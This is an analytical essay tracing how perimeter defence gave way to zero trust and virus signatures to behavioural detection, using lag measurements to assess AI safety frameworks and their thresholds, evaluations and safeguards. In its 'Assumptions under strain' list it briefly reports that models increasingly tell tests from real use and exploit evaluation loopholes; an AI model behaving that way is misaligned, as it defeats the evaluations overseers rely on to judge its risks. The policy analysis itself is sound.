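# How security paradigms were replaced, and what that predicts for AI safety frameworks

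## Security paradigms, threat assumptions and AI safety frameworks

A security paradigm is a field's default way of protecting things, together with the beliefs about attackers that make it seem sensible. For decades, most companies guarded the edge of their computer networks and trusted whatever was inside. Airlines taught crews to cooperate with hijackers. Both practices rested on beliefs about who would attack and how, and both stopped being the default after those beliefs became false. Antivirus software, government certification of secure computers and cryptography went through similar changes.

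Developers of advanced AI may be in the middle of another change of security paradigm. Since 2023, a dozen of them have published AI safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous abilities in a model to tests and safeguards. Like earlier paradigms, these policies rest on beliefs about where harm comes from, and AI changes fast enough that a belief that was reasonable in 2023 may no longer be. The older cases show how long institutions took to notice such a shift and what finally made them change. This gives some basis for predicting what will happen to the frameworks, though how much is debatable.

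### Threat assumptions

Threat assumptions are beliefs about who or what causes harm, by what route and how fast. A householder who fits a lock to the front door assumes that the burglar has no key, and probably also that the burglar will try the door rather than the window and give up after a few minutes. Even a well-built defence depends on its threat assumptions being right. If a former tenant kept a copy of the key, the lock will not keep them out, even if it works as designed and has a stronger bolt.

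Computer security has larger examples. Perimeter defence guards the edge of a network and trusts what is inside, which makes sense as long as the attackers are outside. Its successor, zero trust, checks each request for access, wherever on the network it comes from. Antivirus makers long relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts take from known threats and the software compares with new files. This works if new threats resemble ones already caught. Behavioural detection looks at what a program or user does, so it doesn't depend on that resemblance.

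People seldom write down their threat assumptions, which is one reason nobody notices when those assumptions stop being true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors who check a developer's safety claims state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding expire automatically once a key assumption fails. According to the paper, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

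### Kuhn's paradigms and the survival of old defences

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used it to mean an achievement that a scientific community takes as its model, such as Newton's mechanics, together with the accompanying theory, instruments and standards for a good answer. Most research, which Kuhn called normal science, consists of solving puzzles inside the paradigm. As results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, researchers explain them away or patch the theory. If the patches stop working, the field enters a crisis, which ends when a rival paradigm wins over most of the community. Kuhn used the term loosely, and in a 1969 postscript he distinguished two of its meanings, the commitments a field shares and the model solutions its students learn from.

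Much of this carries over. Security professionals learn a standard defence early, treat breaches as puzzles to solve within it, and patch for a long time before they question their assumptions about the attacker. But security differs in two ways. A threat assumption can be true for years and then become false because attackers adapt to the defence, whereas phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, never existed. Unlike phlogiston, old defences also tend to survive as one layer among several. A company that has moved to zero trust, for example, usually still runs a firewall. So a "replaced" security paradigm is only one that is no longer the default defence.

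In defence in depth, engineers deliberately layer safeguards so that if one misses an attack, another may catch it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers do this. They train the model to limit what it will do, add filters to the released product, and monitor it after release. How much this helps depends on whether the layers share an assumption. Suppose that three layers each miss one attack in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three layers rest on the same false belief about the attacker, they miss the same attacks, and the figure stays near one in ten.

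The newer security defaults already appear as layers in AI safeguards. In the 2026 edition of the same report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues compare the safeguards of twelve companies. One of them, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, lists behavioural anomaly detection among the safeguards for the second of its four risk levels and zero-trust architecture among those for the third.

### Measuring the delay

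Three dates are enough to compare one change with another: the first well-argued public warning (W), the forcing event (F), and the official rule that replaced the old practice (R). A forcing event is the breach, disaster, proof or order after which institutions changed course. The institutional lag is the time from warning to rule, and it divides at the forcing event:

R − W = (F − W) + (R − F)

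In a hypothetical case with a warning in 1990, a breach in 2000 and a rule in 2004, the lag from warning to rule is 14 years. For the first ten years, no decisive event supported the warning, and for the last four, institutions were reacting to the breach.

All of these dates involve judgement. Nearly every defence has had critics from the start, so W depends on which warnings count as well argued. A warning can fairly be counted if its author named the failing assumption and gave a reason or a demonstration, in a document that outsiders could read. Hindsight still distorts the choice, because historians look for the warnings that came true and forget the ones that did not. Private or classified warnings may also be years older than the public one. F is hard to date because officials sometimes cite a dramatic event to justify a change they were already preparing, and one famous breach can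 get the credit for a change that a run of smaller incidents caused.

R is harder to determine than it looks, as the new AI laws show. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sets out the timetables in a guide to these laws. In the European Union, companies had to comply from August 2025, but the regulator could enforce the rules only from August 2026. An Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its central requirement starts a year later. The date of issue is the most sensible default because it marks the institution's decision, though organisations may change their practice well before that date or years after it. A one-year error matters much more when the lag is two years than when it is fifteen.

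### What an AI safety framework contains

Companies give their AI safety frameworks different names, including Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the framework requires the developer to have certain protections in place before going further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides what a framework should cover into risk identification (which harms worry the developer), risk analysis and evaluation (how it will tell that a model could cause them), risk treatment (what it will do then) and risk governance (who decides).

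The risk categories overlap a good deal. In the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, most frameworks cover AI help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, and many also cover AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Cohere, a Canadian company, has a rather different list that includes child sexual exploitation and insecure code.

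For each risk, a developer then sets capability thresholds, stated levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Microsoft's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are typical. A model is medium risk if it gives some help to an existing expert with a known threat. It is high risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to such an expert working on a novel threat, or to a moderately skilled person working on a known one. The high rating therefore depends heavily on how "meaningful" is interpreted. Microsoft may deploy low- and medium-risk models under its ordinary requirements, but it must review high- and critical-risk models further and add protections. A few companies, including xAI and Magic, tie their thresholds to scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. These scores still do not measure the probability of harm, and Bengio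 and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Some consist of expert-level questions. In others, novices attempt a task with and without the model's help, and the difference in their results measures the uplift. Testers have to try hard to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a test that misses some of that ability makes the model look safer than it is.

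The safeguards come in two main kinds. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, since a thief could run the model without the developer's controls. Deployment measures, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, limit what users can get from the model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records how many of the twelve published policies contained each element in December 2025:

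| Element | What the developer commits to | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | Limit misuse of the model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Accountability | Have people inside or outside the company oversee the policy | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the policy from time to time | 12 |
| Weight security | Protect the weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
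| Evaluation timing | Test at stated points or intervals | 9 |
| Halting deployment | Hold back a model if protections are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | Stop building a model if protections are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |

A tick in such a table shows only that a commitment exists, however weak. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, as Stelling and colleagues concede, and they measure documents rather than conduct. The gaps in governance are harder to excuse. It is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.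 The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a report card on nine AI companies, identified the same problem at Google DeepMind, where outsiders still could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

The two rows on halting are probably the most out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments from one version of a framework to the next and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, with no second human coder, so the exact percentage may be unreliable, but the trend towards weaker commitments matches what the Institute's reviewers saw.

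### How far the frameworks have spread

METR proposed the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies, including these three, promised to publish frameworks. Four more companies joined the pledge later. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four frameworks in September 2024. The number more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, but had not grown further by September 2026, when Zhu found twelve developers with frameworks.

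Twelve frameworks is a generous count. Zhu describes all of them as defining capability thresholds, but METR found thresholds in only nine, so nine is the better figure if thresholds are required. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at four prominent developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese model framework that the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

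Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and are now partly required by law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and at least one model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 from 1 January 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists the same three states as of October 2026. The EU requires frameworks less directly. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and they can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice that includes a framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google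 and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies in another way.

These laws let companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains, under SB 53 the state trusts developers, who hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. A mistaken assumption in a company's framework can therefore become the standard against which a regulator checks that company.

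### Assumptions under strain

At least three assumptions in the frameworks look weaker than they did in 2023.

- Tests can settle whether a model has reached a threshold, although Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.
- Safeguards matter mainly at release, which neglects internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release.
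- Simple proxies track danger, a proxy being something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of the danger itself, such as the amount of computation that went into training a model.

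## From the network perimeter to zero trust

Perimeter defence became the standard way to protect a company network in the 1990s. Zero trust became official policy in the United States roughly two decades later, and many organisations are still partway through the change.

### How a firewall works

The main tool of perimeter defence is the firewall, a device between a network and the internet that filters traffic. Data travels in packets, small blocks whose headers give the sender's address, the destination and a port number, which indicates the service the sender wants, such as email or remote login. *Report of IAB Workshop on Security in the Internet Architecture* (Braden, Clark and colleagues, 1994) describes how a filtering router handles packets. An administrator writes rules that each pair a packet profile with an action. The router compares every arriving packet with the profiles and,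 on a match, forwards the packet, drops it, returns an error or logs it. If a packet matches no rule, a default rule usually drops it.

A company's firewall might admit only email to its mail server. An outsider who tries to log in to an accountant's computer fails because the firewall blocks the connection. But the firewall lets in an email with an infected attachment, and if the accountant opens it, the attacker's program runs inside the network. Traffic between the accountant's computer and the company's file server never crosses the firewall, so its rules don't apply. The attacker can then try other machines for weak passwords and unpatched software, moving from one to the next (which security engineers call lateral movement) until they find something worth stealing.

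A firewall that uses an application-level gateway does more than read headers. The gateway receives each request itself and opens a new connection to the server on the user's behalf, so raw packets from outside never get in. However, each application needs its own code. Braden and colleagues also point out that no firewall can keep a sensitive document inside the network if staff are free to email it.

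Organisations had good reason to buy firewalls, because few could keep thousands of computers in good order and an attacker would look for the weakest one. A firewall extended the best security in the organisation to all of them. This helped neglected machines a lot, with little downside, though the best-kept machine lost some connectivity for almost no extra security. Braden and colleagues concluded that firewalls were largely a reaction to the administrative problem of keeping so many computers secure, and that organisations would generally not need them if someone solved it.

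### One request under zero trust

The reference description of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards many organisations outside government also follow. It starts from the premise that an attacker is already on the network, so a company should trust its own network no more than the Wi-Fi in a café.

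One of their examples is an employee with a company laptop who wants to open the human resources application. In outline, this happens:

1. **Request.** A small program on the laptop, the agent, catches the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine, the component that makes the decision.
2. **Identity.** The engine checks which account is asking, how the user proved their identity (with a password and a one-time code, for instance) and what that person's job entitles them to see.
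3. **Device state.** It compares the laptop with the company's records. Is the operating system up to date, is the software approved, does the machine have any known vulnerabilities?
4. **Decision.** The engine weighs these answers together with things like the time, the location, the user's past behaviour and current threat reports. It also applies the application's own minimum requirements, which can be stricter for sensitive data.
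5. **Limited session.** If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the application. The channel closes when the work is done, when the session times out, or when the user fails a repeat check.

Access to the human resources application does not include access to the payroll database, which requires a separate access decision. An intruder who takes over a user's laptop may still reach whatever that user can reach, but can't move freely to other systems.

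Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport. Passengers go through one checkpoint and then wait near the gates, where everyone is trusted. They call this area an implicit trust zone. The aim of zero trust is to shrink it by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the thing it protects.

Under the standard, a system grants access per session, based on a check that may have happened only "sometime recently", so the slogan that zero trust checks every request is slightly overstated. Rose and colleagues also list threats that remain, including stolen credentials, malicious insiders and attacks on the decision process, where an attacker who took over the policy engine would control access to everything.

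### What the early designers knew

The best-known criticism of the network perimeter came from Bill Cheswick, who was building one at AT&T Bell Laboratories. His colleagues there had set up a gateway between the company's internal network and the internet. In November 1988 it kept out the Internet worm, a self-spreading program that slowed much of the internet. But *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) warned that the internal network was still vulnerable. A scan of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs at about that time had found more than 300 with at least one well-known security hole. If the worm had infected the gateway, it could have spread to the machines inside through the connection the gateway allowed for mail. AT&T also had a second, unguarded link to the outside, and escaped infection through it by luck.

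Cheswick wrote that the gateway had left the internal machines untested, and he called the result "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". His remedy was mostly a better gateway, built from two machines. The internal machine offered only three services to the external one, which he assumed attackers might take over. He still thought the machines behind the gateway needed fixing, and he relied on continued scans of them because insiders could easily bring in infected programs.

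Four years later, the question came up at a workshop of about 30 experts held by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that considers the internet's long-term technical design. Braden and colleagues, who wrote up the discussion, called firewalls "a very emotional topic". Critics borrowed Cheswick's image and argued that firewalls foster "a false sense of security", which leads to lax security behind them. They also said that insiders, whom a perimeter does not stop, committed much of the computer crime in companies. Supporters answered that a firewall was an additional safeguard, not a substitute for careful management inside.

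Both camps therefore agreed that the inside needed protection. They disagreed about whether people who had a firewall would keep doing the dull work of securing everything behind it. The critics doubted it, and they seem to have been right. In 2020, Rose and colleagues wrote that agencies still gave users broad access once they were on the internal network, and that unauthorised lateral movement was one of the biggest challenges for the federal government.

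### The Jericho Forum

By 2000 the network border had become harder to find. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces what happened next, using archives and interviews with four founders of the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs who campaigned against relying on the perimeter from 2003 to 2013.

The founders took much of their thinking from a 2001 paper by Jon Measham, a security researcher at Britain's Royal Mail, who coined the word "de-perimeterised". His central example was the cash machine. Some held their banknotes in canisters that stained the notes with ink if forced open. Stained notes were worthless to a thief, so banks could use lighter, less fortified machines and put them in more convenient places. Measham concluded that security should begin with what an asset is worth, and to whom, before considering walls. Encryption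 similarly makes a copied computer file useless to a thief who lacks the key.

The Forum's founders came from large companies, among them Royal Mail, the chemicals company ICI, BP and Standard Chartered Bank. Paul Simmonds, who had run security at the drug company AstraZeneca, recalled that its perimeter contained 137,000 active internet addresses in the 1990s and that its firewall had 2,500 rules. Nobody had documented the rules, and Simmonds did not know what they were. Undocumented rules make a firewall hard to repair, because deleting a rule may cut off a supplier and keeping it may allow access that nobody needs.

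Paul Dorey, who ran security at Barclays and later BP, said that employees needed systems outside the company and outsiders needed systems inside it. Oil companies had to exchange data with the contractors who carried out seismic surveys and maintained rigs, and some of their staff worked from other companies' premises. Traffic was also increasing, and a growing share of it was encrypted end to end, which limited what firewalls could do. Companies could also profit from changing, because a bank that could work safely over the public internet could open in a new country at once, whereas setting up a private link might take a year.

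Simmonds and Dorey gave these interviews in 2022, after their view had prevailed, so their recollections deserve some caution. But Simmonds was already telling journalists in 2004 that company borders were sieves, which stopped "script kiddies" (unskilled attackers who use other people's tools) and let through many threats that were more serious. The experience of a few multinationals was also not typical of business at the time, but the Forum claimed that other companies would soon have the same problems, and the spread of cloud services and remote work largely proved it right.

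The Forum proposed "shrinking perimeters", which meant protecting each device, application or piece of data individually, but it did not want companies to throw away their firewalls. It set out the principles in eleven "commandments" in 2007. Many of the necessary products existed only in basic form. Companies needed better ways to manage identities, for example, and common standards so that one firm's systems could recognise another firm's users. The founders believed that manufacturers were not building these things because they too thought in terms of perimeters, so the Forum approached them as a customer, with a message Simmonds summarised as "If you build it, we will buy it".

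The US Defense Department was also working on the problem. Its "black core" design, which encrypted data from end to end so that it could cross untrusted networks, relied on many of the same ideas. Spencer and Pizio think it may have helped prepare the US government for zero trust.

### Operation Aurora and BeyondCorp

In January 2010 Google announced that attackers based in China had broken into its corporate systems and stolen intellectual property. The same campaign, which became known as Operation Aurora, had targeted at least twenty other large companies. The attackers got in through a flaw in employees' web browsers, so they started on the trusted side of the firewall.

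Google responded with BeyondCorp, a project to stop trusting users and devices just because they were on its internal network. Its engineers put internal applications behind a proxy that staff could reach over the internet, and the proxy granted access based on the user and the condition of the device. An employee in the office went through the same checks as one in a hotel. Google began publishing the design in 2014, which gave other companies evidence that a very large firm could work this way.

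Aurora is a convincing forcing event for Google, but its effect elsewhere was slower and is harder to isolate. Andy Ellis, then chief security officer of the internet company Akamai, also traced his company's move to zero trust back to Aurora. In remarks quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *9 Years After*, he says Akamai needed nine years to settle on its aims and get that far. Aurora can't have prompted the idea of zero trust, because the Jericho Forum had been campaigning for it since 2003.

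### A name that vendors could sell

The name "zero trust" dates from 2010, the year the news of Aurora broke, when John Kindervag, an analyst at the market research firm Forrester, published two papers presenting it as a new model of security. According to Spencer and Pizio, the papers contained little that was new to anyone who had followed the Jericho Forum, which Kindervag credited in a footnote. He added the simple, memorable idea that a network's users should no longer be trusted.

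Kindervag also wrote that a generation of security professionals had grown up with the motto that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. Spencer and Pizio show that earlier engineers knew the soft inside was a problem, contrary to the still-usual story of zero trust, in which they naively trusted everyone behind the wall until somebody noticed the mistake. Cheswick had used the image to describe a weakness, and the 1994 critics had used it as an accusation. In December 2004, well before Kindervag's papers, Avolio complained on a mailing list for firewall specialists about the "loss of historical data" in network security and pointed his readers back to Cheswick's paper.

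If the designers knew, lack of knowledge does not explain the delay. Spencer and Pizio give more weight to the market. The Jericho Forum had spent years telling manufacturers what large customers wanted, but manufacturers acted once zero trust gave them a way to sell it. This explanation has some merit, and selling had mattered before. Ranum, an early firewall designer, thought the technical difficulties of a firewall were small compared with the problem of "selling" upper management on the idea. But archives and interviews are better evidence of how an idea spread than of why companies bought it. Smartphones, cloud computing and Aurora all arrived around the same time, and each gave customers a reason to buy that was unrelated to the name "zero trust".

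The name's commercial success led to the common complaint that "zero trust" has become a marketing label, which vendors attach to almost any product that handles logins or filters traffic. The vocabulary has been loose. Ellis listed "zero trust, BeyondCorp, nano-segmentation, micro-segmentation" as terms for the same goal. Rose and colleagues described zero trust as a set of guiding principles that an organisation cannot adopt just by replacing its technology, and they listed the lack of common terms for design and procurement as one obstacle to adoption. On its security blog, Microsoft credits the Jericho Forum with some of the earliest formal work on zero trust, then explains how Microsoft's own products meet the need. Its history is fair, but buyers who learn about zero trust from a vendor will tend to equate it with that vendor's products.

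Spencer and Pizio raise a different objection, that under the zero trust label security again came to mean a particular set of technologies, this time for identity, access and monitoring, whereas the Forum had asked companies to work out what was valuable and protect it. Suspicion also shifted from the security profession's outdated thinking to users. This fits poorly with the lesson from safety science that people report mistakes more readily when they don't expect blame.

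### From a standard to a federal deadline

In August 2020, NIST published its zero trust standard, which was guidance and set no deadline. Four months later, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to manage their networks. The agencies had installed the update themselves, inside their perimeters.

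In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which gave the heads of federal agencies 60 days to develop a plan for zero trust. The White House mentioned SolarWinds when it announced the order, so that breach plausibly prompted the government to act. It probably explains the order's timing better than its content, since NIST had already finished its zero trust standard.

The White House budget office, OMB, followed with a detailed strategy in January 2022. It covered five areas: identity, devices, networks, applications and data, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades*. OMB's *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024) gives the deadline for the strategy's specific goals as the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 30 September 2024.

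The length of the lag depends on which warning it is measured from. Cheswick publicly identified the weak assumption in 1990, with scan results to support his point, so a strict count to the 2021 order gives 31 years. But he was explaining how to build a perimeter and had no replacement to offer. By 2004 the Jericho Forum was publicly arguing that the perimeter should no longer be the default, and counting from then gives 17 years. The shorter figure better measures how slowly institutions moved, because the necessary tools did not exist for part of the longer period. Rose and colleagues note that earlier federal programmes also tried to restrict access to authorised people, but the technology of the time limited them to mostly fixed rules at a few large choke points.

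### Plans and coverage

Official adoption figures have varied widely because they measure different things. In September 2024, just before the deadline, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, put the 24 largest agencies "all in the high 90% range". Agencies as a whole had gone from 81% to 87% complete, according to GovExec's *Major agencies are close to meeting September zero trust deadline* (2024). The trade publication MeriTalk noted that Martorana did not precisely define the goals these percentages refer to.

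Later findings from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggest that the move to zero trust is much less complete. In June 2025 GAO reported on a federal monitoring programme meant partly to support zero trust. Officials at 21 of 23 agencies said they had not yet fully implemented the programme's capabilities for network security and data protection.

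The most recent audit, GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (November 2026), found that only five of 22 civilian agencies had fully addressed the selected guidance in their zero trust planning. The other 17 gave reasons that included shortages of staff and money. Bracken (2026) reports the details in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, but the headline overstates the finding. GAO assessed plans and did not measure how many systems zero trust protects, and an agency's controls may be better or worse than its plan.

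Twenty of the 22 agencies had complete implementation plans, but only 13 had documented how far zero trust had advanced on all of their most valuable and highest-impact systems. Six had done so in part and three not at all, so the leaders of nine agencies still lacked a full record of progress on these systems in August 2026, nearly two years after the deadline. The gaps in documentation make a figure in the high 90s hard to interpret, though they don't prove that the systems are unprotected. GAO's audit also covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't measure progress at private firms.

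Perimeter defence is still used alongside zero trust. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to combine the two while they modernised. In July 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA released another guide to help agencies move away from perimeter-based designs (Bordoloi, 2026).

The Defense Department has its own deadline, fiscal year 2027. According to MeriTalk, its components must complete 91 listed activities to reach the "target level" of zero trust and 152 to reach the "advanced" level. Such a list is easier to check than an undefined percentage, though completing an activity doesn't prove that an intruder would fail. In late November 2026, a data breach was reported at Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. Experts took it as a sign that zero trust is "a moving target, not an end state", according to *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead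 of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026). The breach alone is weak evidence about whether zero trust works, since the department still has until September 2027 to finish putting it in place.

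## From virus signatures to behavioural detection

Attackers gradually learned to make malware (viruses and other malicious programs) that no stored signature matched. The alternative, behavioural detection, had been described by 1987, but the US government did not require it on its own computers until 2021.

### How signature matching works

To create a signature, an antivirus company starts with a suspicious file that a customer has sent in or a decoy machine has picked up. An analyst takes the file apart to find a string of bytes that every copy contains and ordinary programs do not. The company checks the string against a large collection of harmless files, adds it to a database and sends the new database to its customers. On each customer's computer, a scanner compares files with the database, usually when someone opens or saves them, and blocks any that match.

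Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of computer viruses as a doctoral student, gave the example of a virus that marks every program it infects with the first line "1234567" (Cohen 1984, *Cure of Computer Viruses*). A scanner can stop it by refusing to run programs that begin with that line. This check is fast, takes little computing power, and almost never mistakes a harmless file for an infected one. But if the attacker changes the line to "123456", the scanner misses the virus until someone notices and updates the check.

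Commercial signatures were more robust than this, and a good one could catch close variants of the original. Still, somebody had to encounter a new kind of malware before an analyst could describe it. Krebs on Security (2014), journalist Brian Krebs's blog, recalls that in the late 1990s most antivirus firms had a couple of people in a lab who analysed new malware and then shipped signatures for it. The signatures helped only customers the malware had not yet reached.

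Signature detection also assumes that viruses spread more slowly than vendors can respond. A vendor's other customers remain exposed until it has captured and analysed a new virus and distributed a signature. When viruses travelled by floppy disk over weeks or months, a delay of several days left most people protected. An email campaign can reach all its targets in an hour, in which case even a signature released later that day comes too late to protect them.

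### Cohen's proof

Cohen also showed that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without ever making a mistake. By a virus he meant a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program, it always answers correctly whether that program is a virus.
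2. An attacker writes a program, CV, that contains D and runs it on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing. It infects no other program, so it isn't a virus and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs, so it is a virus and D was wrong again.
5. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Cohen's result rules out a detector that classifies every possible program correctly. People often shorten this to "no program can detect all viruses", which is not quite right, because a program that flags every file detects all viruses but also flags every harmless file. The result doesn't limit how well a detector can do against the malware that people actually write, and Cohen himself pointed out that for any particular virus, some scheme detects it.

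Cohen argued that exact detection by behaviour is also impossible, so the result gives no reason to prefer behavioural detection. His example was a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program. When a compiler compiles a new version of itself, it writes an evolved copy of itself into another file, as a virus does. A legitimate program may use any function of the computer that a virus uses, so a defender has to decide which uses are legitimate. Cohen expected any workable rule to flag some harmless programs and miss some viruses.

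A journal version, Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, brought the results to a wider audience. Other researchers later found similar limits. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists several other tasks that no program can perform perfectly, including matching malware against a given set of templates and finding behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

### Malware that changes faster than the database

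Cohen's 1984 paper also described an "evolutionary" virus, which adds random, meaningless statements between its working parts each time it copies itself. The copies all do the same damage but look different, so a string of bytes from one may not appear in the next. By the early 1990s, attackers were using similar self-changing viruses. Antivirus companies responded with looser signatures and with heuristics, rules of thumb that score a file for suspicious features. Looser rules catch more variants but also flag more harmless files.

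The number of samples grew as well. In 2005 Panda Software, a Spanish antivirus company, reported a new strain every 12 minutes, or 120 a day. In 2016 its competitor McAfee reported four every second, or about 346,000 a day. The two firms may not have counted the same way, and many "new" samples were automatically generated variants of old ones. But each variant could need detecting, and no lab could analyse them by hand at that rate. According to Krebs on Security, the industry spent heavily on automated analysis and for a while seemed to be keeping up.

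Criminals then began testing their malware against antivirus products. "Crypting" services scanned a customer's malware with all the leading products, disguised the code, and repeated the process until none detected it. Some of these services were fully automated. According to Krebs on Security, they were the main reason an infected email attachment had an excellent chance of getting past whatever antivirus the recipient used in the first 12 to 24 hours of a campaign.

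By this point, attackers made sure new malware differed enough from old malware by testing it against the antivirus companies' own scanners and changing it until the scanners no longer detected it.

### Denning's intrusion detection model

An alternative already existed. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, traces it to a report James Anderson wrote for a classified customer in 1980. Anderson wrote that audit records, the logs a computer keeps of its users' actions, could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded a prototype at the research institute SRI. Dorothy Denning, who worked at SRI, described the general model in a paper she presented in 1986 and published in a journal in 1987.

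Denning started from the idea that someone who breaks into a computer will use it abnormally. Denning's system uses audit records to build a profile of each user, including their usual login hours, the programs they run and the number of files they read. It then compares new activity with the profile. In one of the statistical tests, an observation counts as abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the average. If an accountant opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and *d* is 4, the system raises an alarm when the accountant opens more than 80 in a day. It can do this even if the attack has never been used before and nobody knows how the intruder got in.

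In the late 1990s, *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, by Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, applied the same approach to programs. They recorded system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. They found that short sequences of these calls distinguished normal from abnormal operation in several common Unix programs. A mail program that an attacker has taken over tends to make requests in an order it never uses when handling mail.

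Profiles have weaknesses too. Changing jobs, working late before a deadline and installing new software all look abnormal. A patient intruder can gradually increase their activity until the system learns to treat it as normal.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate behavioural detector can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare among the events it examines. The standard treatment, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical site with a few dozen users whose computers produce 1,000,000 audit records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, 20 of those records are malicious.

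Suppose that a detector flags 99% of malicious records and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It then raises about 20 true alerts (20 × 0.99) and about 1,000 false ones (999,980 × 0.001). Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alert is real, where I stands for an intrusion and A for an alert:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

= (0.00002 × 0.99) / (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 1.9%

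Better detection hardly helps, since a detector that caught all 20 malicious records would raise the figure only to 2.0%. Fewer false alarms help enormously:

| Harmless records wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 20 | 66% |

The way people respond to alerts makes this worse. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggest that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A guard who has learned to ignore the alarm provides little protection, and burglars have long known to test an alarm system during the day, when staff expect it to go off by mistake.

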